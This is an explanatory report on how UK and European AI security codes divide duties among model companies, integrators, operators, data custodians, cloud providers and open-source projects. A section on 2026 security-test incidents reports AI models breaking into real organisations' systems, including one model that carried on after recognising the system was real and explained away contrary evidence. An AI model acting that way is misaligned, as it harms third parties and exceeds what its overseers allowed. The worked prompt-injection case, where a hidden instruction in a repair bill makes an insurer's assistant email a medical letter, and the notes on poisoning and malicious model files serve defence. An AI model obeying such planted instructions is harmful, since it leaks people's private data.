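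When IFF asked the 150 businesses that had or intended to have such practices what they were, 29% did not know. The practice named most often was firewalls for AI, by 27%. DSIT deliberately included many medium and large businesses and did not weight the results, so they do not represent UK businesses as a whole.

The newer survey is more representative. Between August and December 2025, the research company Ipsos surveyed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. In a new question, Ipsos asked these businesses whether they had specific cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks from using AI.

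| Answer | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| Have practices or processes | 24% | 27% |
| Plan to introduce them within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| Have no plans | 31% | 28% |

The business sample has an effective size of 1,376 after weighting, according to DSIT's technical report. If the AI group made up 31% of that sample, the margin of error on the 24% figure would be about four percentage points either way.

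The difference between 40% and 24% does not show that security got worse. The earlier figure covers only businesses that already used AI, while the later one includes some that were still considering it and had no system to protect. The questions also differ, and "risks from the use of AI" could include an employee pasting a confidential file into a public chatbot, which has little to do with most of the operators' provisions.

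Neither survey measured whether operators could restore an AI system or told end-users about model updates. The 2025 questionnaire tested awareness of the government's codes on software and cyber governance, but not its AI Code. The surveys suggest that most operators had no security practices specific to AI, but do not show how many meet any of the 11 provisions.

Concern about AI security is more widespread than action. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 87% of respondents named AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. In an LGA survey of councils, 81% of respondents called cyber security the greatest risk of AI. Neither group is comparable with DSIT's sample of businesses, but the figures make it less likely that operators are unaware of the problem.

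### Can a small operator do all this?

Small operators may lack both the skills for these tasks and the bargaining power to make suppliers help. Businesses with fewer than ten employees make up 81% of UK businesses, excluding sole traders, according to DSIT's technical report. The person in charge of cyber security had an IT job in only 3% of these small businesses. One owner told interviewers they had asked the family's grandchildren for recommendations, but the advice went "too deep".

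Money seems to be a smaller problem for larger organisations. In DSIT's longitudinal survey, 5% of medium and large businesses and 10% of charities said their cyber security budgets were insufficient and could leave them exposed.

The government addresses the skills problem with an implementation guide, which Sotiropoulos wrote for charities, councils and small firms as well as large companies. Its scenarios include a small shop with a chatbot that recommends products and tracks orders, and a council with a chatbot that handles planning applications. Both use another company's model through an API. The guide's solutions are optional, so a small operator can meet a provision in a cheaper way if one exists.

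However, guidance often fails to reach small firms or change what they do. DSIT found that only 13% of businesses with fewer than 50 employees had heard of the NCSC's guides for small businesses. Among businesses of all sizes that knew of some government guidance, 38% had made at least one change in response and 46% had done nothing. Some owners wanted a very simple guide to what to think about, but the implementation guide works through the Code provision by provision.

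A guide also cannot give a small firm more bargaining power. A shop that pays £20 a month for a chatbot is unlikely to persuade a model company to give it a test report or a longer notice period. The central assessments that the LGA proposes would address this, because one organisation could negotiate for hundreds of customers. Outside security firms could also keep logs and test model changes for many clients. DSIT found that 44% of businesses with fewer than ten employees already had an external cyber security provider, as did 64% of those with 10 to 49.

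Some of the 11 provisions are simple enough for almost any operator to meet. A shop owner, for example, can write a page of guidance, announce a change and explain why the shop chose a particular product. But the shop can keep logs only if the supplier's product can produce them, and it can restore only the settings it controls.

A small operator can also reduce its security work by limiting what its system can do. One small business told DSIT's interviewers that its only AI was a heavily restricted chatbot on its website, which it described as "like talking to our website." If a chatbot can read only public pages and has no tools, a successful prompt injection cannot expose private files. The recovery plan can be to switch the chatbot off, since visitors can still read the website.

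## Which duties are shared, and what must one party pass to the other?

The European standard has 28 joint duties, which give developers and system operators the same task. It also has hand-over duties, which require one party to give another something, such as a warning, a test result or a security update. Weak hand-over duties can undermine joint ones, because a firm may be unable to do its part of a joint task without information that only another firm has.

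### How firms can divide a joint duty

ETSI rarely explains how the parties should divide a joint task. Sometimes both have to do the same work, and sometimes each looks after its own part of the system. In other cases the work only needs to be done once, and each party could leave it to the other. The table applies eight joint requirements to the insurer's assistant.

| Joint requirement | What the firms have to do | How the work divides |
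|---|---|---|
| Analyse threats | The model company considers theft and poisoning; the integrator and the insurer consider what the assistant reads and can do | Mostly separate, but firms can miss attacks that cross layers |
| Grant only necessary permissions | The integrator works out what the assistant needs; the insurer grants it | One task in two halves, which each may leave to the other |
| Check outside components | The integrator checks the model; the insurer checks the assistant | Separate, unless the insurer also checks the model |
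| Re-run evaluations on released models | The integrator and the insurer both test the model | The same work, repeated on purpose |
| Review access control | Each firm reviews its own accounts, data and programming interfaces | Separate |
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Each firm tells outsiders how to report flaws | Separate, but nobody has to forward a report |
| Plan for incidents and recovery | Each firm writes and tests its own plans | Separate plans for the same event |
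| Dispose of data and models | Each firm deletes its own copies | Separate, but only the firm that decides to stop has a clear duty |

Threat analysis is weakest where an attack needs flaws in two layers. The model company may note that its model sometimes follows instructions contained in documents, and the insurer may note that the assistant can email customers' files. Neither fact looks alarming on its own, and ETSI does not require the firms to compare their analyses. ETSI does require a new analysis when a setting changes, but does not specify which party must do it. If the insurer later let the assistant approve small payments, the integrator might never hear about it.

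The provision on permissions is stricter. Developers and system operators "shall ensure" that an AI system has only the permissions it needs on other systems, and they must assess the risk. If the assistant can email any address when it only needs to write to people involved in a claim, the integrator and the insurer have each failed to meet the requirement.

It is less clear how far down the supply chain a firm must look. The integrator has to assess the model because it uses the model directly. For the insurer, the outside component is the whole assistant, and ETSI does not specify whether the insurer must also assess the model inside it. The model company would have to answer the same questions for thousands of customers if every firm examined everything beneath it, but if each looked only one step down, the insurer would rely on the integrator's opinion of a company the insurer has never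 dealt with. The integrator could solve much of this by sharing its assessment, but no provision requires or recommends that it do so.

After its consultation, the UK government added the requirement to re-run evaluations. This deliberate repetition is useful because the tester does not have to trust the first results and can try the model in the setting where it will be used. However, ETSI does not specify which evaluations to repeat, and the insurer cannot repeat the model company's exact tests without knowing what they were. With a hosted model, test attacks may also look like a real attack and trigger the model company's defences, so the insurer would be wise to ask the company first.

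Reporting a flaw is simplest when one company controls the whole product, as with EchoLeak. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes three prompt-injection flaws in Google's Gemini products, which Google patched after researchers disclosed them. The insurer's assistant would have three disclosure policies from three firms. A researcher who knew the assistant only from the insurer's emails would probably write to the insurer, which can't repair the model or the integrator's program.

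Incident plans can fail in a similar way. The insurer might plan to start by asking the integrator to switch off the email tool, while the integrator expects the insurer to revoke the assistant's account. Each plan could pass when tested separately. A joint exercise would quickly expose the problem, but ETSI requires only that each party test its own plans.

A developer or system operator that decides to decommission a model or system has to involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and settings. If the insurer retired the assistant, it would delete its own copies, but the integrator might still hold a searchable index of claims, and the model company might have kept some of the requests. The insurer therefore needs a contract term that requires both to delete their copies and confirm that they have done so. ETSI also requires a firm that decides to "transfer or share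 ownership" of a model to securely dispose of it, which makes sense for a firm that gives the model up but not for one that will keep using it.

One joint provision does include a rule for dividing the work. Developers, system operators and data custodians have to check and clean data and inputs "based on their access" to them. The insurer would check the claims files, and the model company would check its training data. No party would have to check material it cannot see. ETSI could apply the same rule to monitoring, where both parties should watch for changes in behaviour but each can see only part of the system.

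### What one firm has to give another

The next table covers the main things developers pass on. "External" means the provision applies only when the developer and the system operator are different organisations.

| What passes | From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats that developers cannot resolve | Developer | System operator, then end-users | Shall |
| How people's data will be used, accessed and stored | External developer | System operator, then end-users | Shall |
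| Information for guidance on using the system | External developer | System operator, who writes the guidance for end-users | Shall |
| Security updates and notice of them | Developer | System operator, then end-users | Shall, "where possible" |
| Hashes of released model components | Developer | Anyone who receives the components | Shall |
| Help with testing before deployment | Developer | System operator | Unclear |
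| Design documentation and maintenance plans | Developer | System operator and data custodian | Should |
| Findings from tests | Developer | System operator | Should |
| Help with model changes, such as preview versions | Developer | System operator | Should |
| Log of changes to prompts and settings | Developer | System operators and end-users with access to the model | Optional ("can") |

It is unclear whether developers must help with testing, because only the system operator is the subject of "shall". A developer that refused would undermine the provision, but an auditor might find it hard to say that the developer had broken it.

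All of these pass from the developer towards the end-user. No provision requires a system operator to tell a developer what it will use a system for, which permissions it has granted, or that an attack has succeeded. This is a serious omission because the same model may serve thousands of operators. If the insurer reported a successful attack, the model company could look for the same wording in other customers' traffic and train the next model to resist it.

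ETSI also sets no deadlines for these hand-overs. If each of the three firms behind the insurer's assistant took five working days to review a warning and pass it on, the claims staff would receive it three weeks after the model company finished its analysis.

### Why documentation and test findings should be more than a recommendation

System operators have to analyse threats, test the system before deployment and warn end-users about its limitations. They can do this better with the developer's documentation and test findings, but sharing either is only a recommendation ("should") for developers. The UK government said that requiring developers to share documentation could be complex for them, but did not explain how. It gave no reason for only recommending that they share test findings, and its response records only that the provision was renumbered.

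There are reasonable arguments for the weaker word. A volunteer who releases an open-source model may not know who is using it, though they could publish the documentation alongside the model. Detailed findings can also help attackers, but a developer could share a summary of what it tested and how often attacks succeeded, without including the attacks themselves.

If the model company withholds its findings, operators have only their own tests, which are too small to tell them much. Suppose the insurer gives the assistant 100 documents with hidden instructions and it follows none of them. If attacks really succeed 2% of the time, the insurer would still see no failures in about 13% of such tests, because 0.98^100 is roughly 0.13. With 95% confidence, the insurer could conclude only that the rate is below about 3%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, it would need to test about 3,000 documents without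 a failure. A model company can test that many in an afternoon, though its tests would not reproduce the insurer's files and permissions.

Two requirements partly make up for the weak recommendations. If testing reveals a threat that the developer cannot resolve, the developer must tell system operators. An external developer must also supply "all necessary information" for the guidance to end-users, which must cover limitations and possible failure modes. A model company that told its customers nothing therefore could not claim to follow the standard. It could still withhold the success rate of attacks, which is the figure the insurer needs most, because the standard only recommends describing unresolved threats in detail.

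### Lists of components

A bill of materials is a list of everything that went into a product, usually in a format that software can read. Sotiropoulos distinguishes a software bill of materials, which covers programs, versions and licences, from a machine-learning bill of materials, which covers models, datasets, parameters and training configurations.

Suitable formats for such a list already exist. CycloneDX, which OWASP maintains, has been able to describe machine-learning models since 2023, and the Linux Foundation's SPDX format added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. But the European standard in force in 2026 does not require anyone to produce the list. ETSI includes CISA's page on software bills of materials among the references for Principle 7, but the standard's references are not necessary for conformance.

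ETSI requires developers, system operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets, including how these connect to each other, but no provision requires them to share it. An insurer using an AI assistant supplied by an integrator could therefore keep a complete inventory in which the assistant appears as a single item. If researchers found a flaw in a program that reads scanned bills, the insurer would have to ask the integrator whether the assistant contained that program. If the integrator had provided a bill of materials listing the assistant's components, the insurer could search for the program's name and version itself.

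A bill of materials would be less informative about the model. Like hashes and data records, it could not be used to confirm which model a supplier's servers were running or to detect poisoned data. The list would also go out of date if an agent loaded a new tool while running. Because it covers components, it might omit the assistant's ability to email anyone.

### One leaked letter, provision by provision

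In the leak recorded in the insurer's log, a hidden instruction in a repair bill made the assistant email out a medical letter from another claim. The leak shows how these duties work together. Suppose the firms' records contain the following facts.

| Party | What it did | Result under the European standard |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Tested the model and warned the integrator that hidden instructions sometimes work | Met the requirements to test and to pass on unresolved threats |
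| Model company | Did not share how often they worked | Ignored a recommendation |
| Integrator | Did not pass the warning to the insurer | Missed a requirement |
| Integrator | Tested the assistant, but only with ordinary bills | Met the wording on testing, but probably missed the requirement to design for attacks |
| Integrator and insurer | Let the assistant open any claim and email any address, without assessing the risk | Both missed the requirement on permissions |
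| Insurer | Put the assistant into use without a test of its own | Missed a requirement |
| Insurer | Logged the request, the documents and the email | Met a requirement |
| Insurer | Read the log only after a customer complained | Ignored a recommendation |

Letting the assistant email addresses that were not on the claim did the most damage. The integrator could have blocked such emails, and the insurer could have refused to accept the assistant without that limit. The ETSI standard makes both responsible but does not rank their failures, so it would not help them settle who should pay.

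It is also hard to decide whether the model company met every requirement. Developers and system operators have to ensure that AI systems can "withstand" adversarial attacks. On a strict reading, a single successful attack shows that the system failed this requirement. But ETSI accepts that some risk will remain after a firm has applied its controls, and it sets no acceptable failure rate. A model that resists 98 attacks in 100 might therefore pass or fail, depending on the auditor.

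It is also unclear whether anyone had to search the repair bill for hidden text when it arrived. The provision on checking and cleaning inputs applies "when designing the model" and when revising it. Searching every incoming document would be a sensible way to withstand attacks, and the integrator could compare the text a person sees with the text the model receives. However, ETSI does not specify this routine check or assign it to a party.

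After the leak, the insurer has no duty to tell the model company. Both the integrator and the insurer should help the people affected, and should agree the process for this in contracts with end-users. The customer whose letter leaked has a contract with the insurer but has never used the assistant, so ETSI's wording leaves this person without an agreed process. The insurer should settle in advance which firm will call the customer and which will explain what happened.

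### Security tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. Developers run these tests before release to find out how well a model can hack, and the targets are normally invented companies on a simulated network. The models from Anthropic, Meta and Google were all tested in environments supplied by Irregular, which evaluates models for AI developers.

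Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its testing partner, and neither firm knew about the connection until the review.

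A fourth incident, from January, became known in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same partner, which SecurityWeek identifies as Irregular.

Anthropic and Meta described responsibility differently. Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". According to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving the model internet access and promised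 a full retrospective.

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google's vice president of security engineering said her team had contacted those affected and worked with its partner on changes to the partner's testing processes (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). She did not explicitly assign blame, but the only process changes she mentioned were the partner's.

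Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* accepts that internet access was "unintentionally made available" and that its staff did not notice that an invented company's name matched a real web domain. Irregular adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations and were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity anyway. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

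Responsibility depends on whether the cause was a misconfiguration or a misunderstanding. Irregular is mostly at fault if it had agreed to block internet access and chose the wrong setting, but both firms are at fault if they never agreed on the setting. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that the evaluations typically did have internet access. This suggests a misunderstanding, although it comes from one anonymous person.

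The European standard fits these tests imperfectly, because it covers attacks on AI systems and here the AI systems did the attacking. Its roles are also hard to assign. The AI companies were developers, and Irregular was the closest to a system operator, but Anthropic wrote instructions for the tests and reviewed the results, so it may have been an operator as well. If the joint duty on permissions extends to internet access, both firms had to limit the models to the access they needed. Developers must also carry out due diligence on outside providers. Meta would therefore still share responsibility, despite its explanation.

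The developers alone were responsible for how their models behaved. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. By 31 August its emphasis had changed, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to weak operational security and to two problems in the models, which explained away evidence that the targets were real and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. One older Claude model carried on after recognising that it was in a real system, whereas Google's model, according to Sabin, stopped once it realised this. A sealed test environment would have prevented the harm in both cases, but only a developer could train a model to stop when it recognises that a system is real.

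Anthropic also admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. These include:

- blocking internet access by default and verifying this before each evaluation
- stating in the prompt which systems and actions are out of bounds
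- monitoring each test as it runs and stopping it if the model goes outside the agreed limits

The first practice gives the tester a specific job that each firm could previously assume the other had done. This practice would not have prevented a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so preventing harm depended on setting clear limits and having someone watch the model.

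Irregular plans a clearer process for recording each test's setup and assumptions and agreeing them with its customers. This would pass information from the firm that runs a system to the firm that made the model, a direction that ETSI's hand-over duties neglect. Irregular told Gold and Sabin that the Meta and Google cases involved the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it had notified all the relevant AI companies in late July. The European standard would not have required Irregular to warn its other customers.

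## Where do data suppliers, cloud providers, integrators and open-source projects fit?

Like testing firms such as Irregular, firms that supply data, rent out computers, resell models or give them away fit the roles of developer and system operator badly. The table shows where each would probably fall under the UK Code.

| Who | Probable role | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Data custodian | It has no duty to warn the firms that use its data |
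| Cloud provider | Depends on the service | It has no role of its own |
| Integrator | System operator, and usually developer | It shares both roles with other firms |
| Reseller | None | It has no duty to pass on a warning |
| Open-source project | Developer | It may not know who uses its model |
| Model-sharing website | None, unless it also runs the models | It could check files but has no duty to |

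The UK government's list of common cases, published to help organisations find their role, is not fully consistent. Under the list, a software vendor that creates AI and runs it on its own infrastructure is likely to be both a developer and a system operator, but any other organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use is only a developer. Both would have both roles under the general definitions, so a bank that builds its own fraud detector should also follow the provisions for system operators.

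### What data custodians have to do

Like developers and system operators, data custodians must keep an inventory of their assets, track and secure them, protect sensitive data from unauthorised access, and check and clean the data they can see. The UK government also requires custodians, and only custodians, to ensure that the intended use of a system suits the sensitivity of "the data it was trained on".

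Those words fit the insurer's assistant poorly, because the model company trained the model on other data and the assistant only retrieves the insurer's claims files when it needs them. Read literally, the provision requires nobody to ask whether medical letters are suitable material for an assistant that can send email. Sotiropoulos interprets it more broadly. In the guide's chatbot scenario, the custodian reviews how people will use the chatbot and who can access it, even though the organisation uses another company's model. The broader interpretation is better because a leaked letter does the same harm whether the model memorised it or retrieved it.

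Custodians have a right to join the developer's discussions about data only if they are part of its organisation, so the insurer would have to secure this right in its contract with the integrator. When a firm retires a system, it only has to involve the custodians, but Sotiropoulos recommends that they actively approve any transfer or deletion of a chatbot's fine-tuning data.

The guide mostly treats custodianship as a job inside the developer's organisation. In a small team that builds an open model, one member acts as the custodian. At a large model company, a board that includes legal and data protection experts approves the use of data. This advice is practical for data the developer already holds, but less useful for dealing with an outside supplier.

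### Why the name changed, and why one system can have several custodians

In data protection law, a data controller decides why and how personal data is processed. The UK government consulted the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, before replacing "data controller" with "data custodian" in its Code. The new role is wider in one respect, because it also covers data that is not about people. For example, sensor readings from an aircraft engine can have a data custodian even though they usually have no data controller.

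The controller and the custodian can also be different firms. The insurer is both controller and custodian of its claims files. If the integrator keeps a searchable index of those files on the insurer's instructions, the insurer normally remains the controller. But if the integrator decides which of its engineers can open the index, it would also be a custodian. A firm therefore cannot work out its security duties from its role in data protection law alone.

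The UK government expects some systems to have several custodians, because the data may come partly from the organisation that deploys the system and partly from public databases and other sources. This makes sense for a company that sells datasets, but it leads to an odd result for public web pages. The owner of a cookery website controls the integrity of its recipes, and a model company may have trained on them. A literal reading would make the owner a custodian who must judge whether the intended use of an unknown model is appropriate. It is more workable to treat a developer as the custodian of whatever it copies.

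Custodians have no hand-over duties. If a data supplier discovers that someone has tampered with a dataset it sold last year, no provision requires it to tell the buyers. Sotiropoulos partly fills this gap by advising buyers to seek assurances from outside data providers and to record a contact for each commercial dataset. Buyers would also benefit from a contract term that requires the supplier to report tampering.

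Custodians can now measure some of what they are responsible for. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, September 2026) describes an ETSI report, TR 104 180, with 18 measures of data quality, each with a formula. They cover basic quality (such as completeness and accuracy), usability, fairness and privacy. The researchers behind the report also built an open-source tool that scores a dataset against all 18.

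They tried the measures on engine sensor readings and on a US census dataset long used in machine learning. The engine data scored well. In the census data, age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals, and sensitive fields were in plain text. These results would give a custodian good reason to restrict the uses of a system trained on that data.

The measures are less useful against data poisoning. A poisoned document can be complete, up to date and free of duplicates, and the poisoned text that Hu and colleagues planted looked like ordinary technical writing. A good score therefore shows that a dataset is well kept but doesn't rule out poisoning.

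### Cloud providers

The UK Code mentions cloud providers in only one provision, which recommends that developers and system operators ensure their cloud contracts "support compliance with the above requirements". This provision is at the end of Principle 6, so "above" does not clearly include the later provisions on supply chains, logging and data deletion. Customers should cover these in the contract anyway, because they cannot delete a backup that only the cloud provider can reach.

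Customers also have a stronger duty to carry out due diligence on any external provider they choose to work with. This includes cloud providers, although the duty does not name them. Sotiropoulos advises customers to ask cloud and model providers for evidence that the providers follow the Code. A small team that cannot get this evidence can read the provider's public documentation and record its findings on a wiki page.

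A cloud provider may have duties of its own, depending on what it sells:

- If it only rents out computers, it is probably neither a developer nor a system operator.
- If it runs a model that customers reach through an API, it is arguably a system operator, because the role includes firms that deploy AI for other organisations under contract.
- If it trained or adapted that model, it is a developer too.

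Large cloud companies do all three, so the same company can have different duties to two customers.

In the guide's example of a good contract, the makers of a chatbot ask their model provider to commit to encryption, separate storage for their data, limited logging and a ban on retraining the model with customer data. When the provider refuses to put these terms in the contract, the chatbot makers switch to one that will. This works only if another provider offers a comparable model and the customer can afford to switch. A firm that has built its prompts, tests and tools around one model may find it cheaper to accept the refusal, which the Code would allow because the provision is only a recommendation.

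### Integrators and resellers

An integrator is a system operator even if it never uses the system itself. It is also a developer if it creates the system, as the insurer's integrator did. A firm hired only to maintain an existing assistant is an operator under the European standard, which covers maintenance, but it may have no role under the UK Code.

The integrator and the insurer are both operators, so each has a duty to tell end-users about updates and explain the system's limitations. Two notices could confuse the claims staff, or each firm might assume the other had sent one. The insurer is better placed to write to its own staff, but it needs the integrator to supply the facts in time.

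The UK government says that organisations which sell or offer models and components, but have no part in developing or deploying them, are "not likely to be in scope" of the UK Code. It refers them to its codes on software and cyber governance instead.

Excluding resellers is reasonable when they only take orders, since they cannot test or repair the product. But the reseller may be the only firm that knows who the customers are. If the model company finds a threat it can't resolve, it must tell system operators, and it can't do so without their names. The Code does not require the reseller to forward the warning or share its customer list, so a model company that sells through a reseller should make forwarding warnings a condition of the resale contract.

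The exclusion also does not cover every firm called a reseller. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a cloud platform that hosts a company's model while "acting as a reseller". A platform that runs the model on its own servers is helping to deploy it, so it could not easily claim to be out of scope.

### When does an operator become a developer?

A firm that adapts an AI model or system counts as a developer, but the UK government does not say how large the change must be. The table applies the definition to changes the insurer might make to its assistant.

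| Change | Is the insurer now a developer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switches on an option that the integrator built and tested | Probably not | It is using the system as supplied |
| Adds another folder of claims to the search | Probably not | The system was designed to search such files |
| Rewrites the system prompt | Depends on the change | The prompt is part of the system, but some edits are trivial |
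| Connects a new tool, such as payments | Probably | The system can now do something new |
| Fine-tunes the model through the model company's API | Yes | It has adapted the model, although it never holds the weights |
| Fine-tunes a copy of a model on its own servers | Yes | It has adapted the model and has to protect the new weights |

In one of the guide's scenarios, a software company fine-tunes an open-access model to detect fraud. Sotiropoulos gives this company the duties of a full developer, such as tracking its training data and publishing hashes of the models it shares with clients.

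It is harder to say whether changing the system prompt makes an organisation a developer. The guide's chatbot scenario suggests a low threshold, because an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's model has to keep versions of its prompts, log changes to them and test the chatbot before release. All three tasks come from provisions that apply only to developers. But this organisation built the chatbot itself, so the scenario does not settle whether a customer who edits one paragraph of a finished product's system prompt becomes a developer.

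A sensible way to judge a change is to ask whether the earlier security test results still apply to the system. They would if the insurer only changed the assistant's greeting, but not if it added a line allowing the assistant to approve payments of up to £200, because nobody has tested what an attacker could do with that power by hiding an instruction in a repair bill. Adding a new tool would almost always make the earlier results out of date. EU law has its own rules on when modifying a system makes a firm a provider.

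Fine-tuning the model would change the insurer's role, and the number of provisions it has to consider could rise from 51 to all 72. The model company would keep its duties for the original model, but its test results and published hashes would no longer apply to the version in use.

The insurer could become a developer without anyone there deciding that it should, for example if a claims manager with access to the system prompt edits it. Sotiropoulos recommends giving only certain staff access to prompts and putting changes through a controlled release process. The insurer could also leave all such changes to the integrator, which already has a developer's duties and the related records.

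### Which provisions change for open-source projects?

A project that publishes a model is a developer, even if the model is free. The UK government accepts that some of the developers' provisions are "less applicable" to AI systems involving open-source models and leaves the details to the implementation guide. The guide includes a scenario about a small organisation with an open-access language model, which others can download and run.

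| Measure | Adjustment for the small organisation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and an API gateway | Not applicable | None given, but users can run the model themselves |
| Watching API use for attacks | Give customers guidelines on monitoring | The project cannot see how others use its model |
| A formal risk management framework | Describe the team's risk assessments on a wiki page | Small team |
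| Formal approval of threat analyses | Use standard templates and free diagram tools | Small organisation |
| A supply-chain security framework | Consult the published guidance | Small organisation |
| Measuring how well people check outputs | "Nice to have" | Small organisation |
| Monitoring for drift | No action | The model is new and does not learn from use |

Only the first two adjustments have much to do with openness. Most of the others depend on the size of the team, so a large company that publishes a model's weights could not rely on them. The guide has no scenario for unpaid volunteers. The small organisation it describes plans to sell support agreements, which would give it some income and a list of at least some of its users.

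Elsewhere in the same scenario, Sotiropoulos suggests that the organisation offer an API that returns legal references with its answers. If it offers one to outside customers, the adjustment for APIs no longer holds, and the provision on API attacks applies to it as to any other developer.

A small project can meet most of the remaining duties with public tools. It can publish its hashes on its own website as well as the sharing site, and require contributors to give the web address and date of any data they submit. It can invite outside experts to attack the model and publish a summary of their findings. The guide also suggests providing a contact address for vulnerability reports and promising to reply within 48 hours.

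An open-source project cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If it discovers a backdoor, it can post a warning and a new version, but some users will never see them. Sotiropoulos advises the project to recommend extra protection, such as an isolated environment, to customers who cannot move off an old version. The firms that run the model would then have to set up that protection themselves.

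The guide gives an example of how much work it can take to use an undocumented model. A fraud-detection company finds a model on a public sharing site. The model raises fewer false alarms than any rival, but it has no documentation, and its developer cannot provide more details. The company records its comparison with other models and uses it anyway. It scans the file, tests the model against attacks, tries it first on low-risk cases, tells the affected users and hires former members of the development team to help with testing.

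These are strong precautions, but the company took the risk because fewer false alarms would help it sell its product. The Code requires a firm to be able to justify such a choice but doesn't specify what counts as a good justification.

### Malicious models and packages

An attacker can make a model dangerous without poisoning its training, by adding malicious code to the file that stores it. Developers package a model into a file so that others can load it, a step called serialisation. Some file formats can contain program code as well as numbers, and the computer runs this code as it opens the file. The malicious code can therefore take over the machine before anyone uses the model.

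In 2025, researchers were still finding such files on popular model-sharing sites, whose security checks had not flagged them. Under the UK Code, someone who uploads a doctored model is a developer, but the Code is voluntary and a criminal will not follow it. The sites offer models without developing or deploying them, so they are probably outside the Code, although they could scan each upload once for thousands of users.

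The firm that downloads the model file has to assess the risks of outside components, follow secure supply-chain processes and repeat evaluations on the model. The evaluations help least, because a doctored model can answer every test question correctly. Choosing a format that holds only numbers, or scanning the file and opening it first on an isolated machine, is more effective. Sotiropoulos also advises the fraud-detection company to keep approved models in an internal store and use only those in its live system.

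Attackers have also altered the software around models. In 2024, they compromised a published AI library so that installing it also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the user's computer. Users could have noticed the extra load on their machines, and a cloud provider might have seen it too. The library's maintainers could have noticed a release they had not written.

Open-source maintainers who write a supporting library may not be developers under the Code, because they have not necessarily created an AI model or system. The clearest duty falls on the developer or operator that installs the software.

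This kind of attack complicates the usual advice to update quickly. Sotiropoulos recommends that a chatbot's makers fix critical flaws within 48 hours, and suggests automatic updates where possible. If an attacker has tampered with the newest release, a firm that installs updates automatically will be among the first victims. The guide pairs automatic updates with tests for broken functions, but these could miss a hidden mining program that leaves every function working.

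The guide's other advice helps more. A firm can restrict package installs to its own internal copy of the public collection. It could hold ordinary releases there for a few days, so that others have time to find problems, and let urgent security fixes through after a closer look. The same approach would suit the tools that agents load. In the replications by Wang, Alam and colleagues, components changed after approval were among the most dangerous hazards.

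### Who is responsible for three common controls?

The UK government divides duties by role, regardless of where a model runs. But where a model runs determines which firm can apply a given control. The table applies the Code to three versions of the insurer's assistant: one with the model on the model company's servers, one with a downloaded model on the insurer's servers, and one with a model that the integrator has fine-tuned.

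| Control | Hosted by the model company | Run by the insurer | Fine-tuned by the integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering | The model company filters requests; the integrator and the insurer check documents first | The integrator and the insurer, since the model's maker sees no requests | As for the other two, depending on where it runs; the integrator also checks the training examples |
| Weight storage | The model company | The insurer secures its copy; the maker has a duty only if the weights are confidential | The integrator, even if the model company stores the weights |
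| Tool permissions | The integrator and the insurer | The integrator and the insurer | The integrator and the insurer |

Responsibility for tool permissions stays with the same party because the permissions depend on the insurer's files and email, not on the model. Responsibility for input filtering shifts the most, because a firm that switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one loses the model company's filters and has to replace them.

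The duty to protect confidential weights is the most likely to cause confusion. It applies only to developers, so if the model company licensed a secret model to run on the insurer's servers, the insurer would hold the weights but would not be subject to this duty. The insurer would still have to secure its assets and control access to models under two joint provisions. Fine-tuning a public model on old claims creates a different problem, because the new version might reveal medical details. Its weights therefore need protection that the original weights did not.

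Industry groups and cloud companies have divided the roles more finely. The AI Controls Matrix from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has separate roles for cloud providers, model providers, application providers, customers, and firms that supply the services connecting models to applications. Cloud providers therefore have a role of their own, which they lack in the UK Code. The matrix would also class the integrator as an application provider and the insurer as a customer.

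Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI divides a system into the platform, the application and the way people use it. The customer takes on more responsibility as it moves from a finished product to a model it runs itself. AWS sorts the customer's project into one of five scopes, from using a public app to training a model from scratch. Google's Secure AI Framework distinguishes model creators from model consumers. This distinction is no finer than the UK Code's and would put the integrator and the insurer in the same group.

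All of these would make the model company responsible for storing the weights of a hosted model. They are built around the choice between using a hosted model and running one on the customer's own servers, so they are more useful than the UK Code to a customer making that choice. Except for the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, they are less useful than the Code for dividing work between an integrator and its client.

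Microsoft, AWS and Google sell the services whose responsibilities they are dividing up, so they have an interest in where the customer's share begins. Their responsibility models can still accurately describe what each company intends to do. But if a vendor's diagram shows input filtering as "shared" and the contract does not mention it, the insurer should ask which attacks the vendor filters and plan to handle the rest itself.

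## Which of these duties are legally binding?

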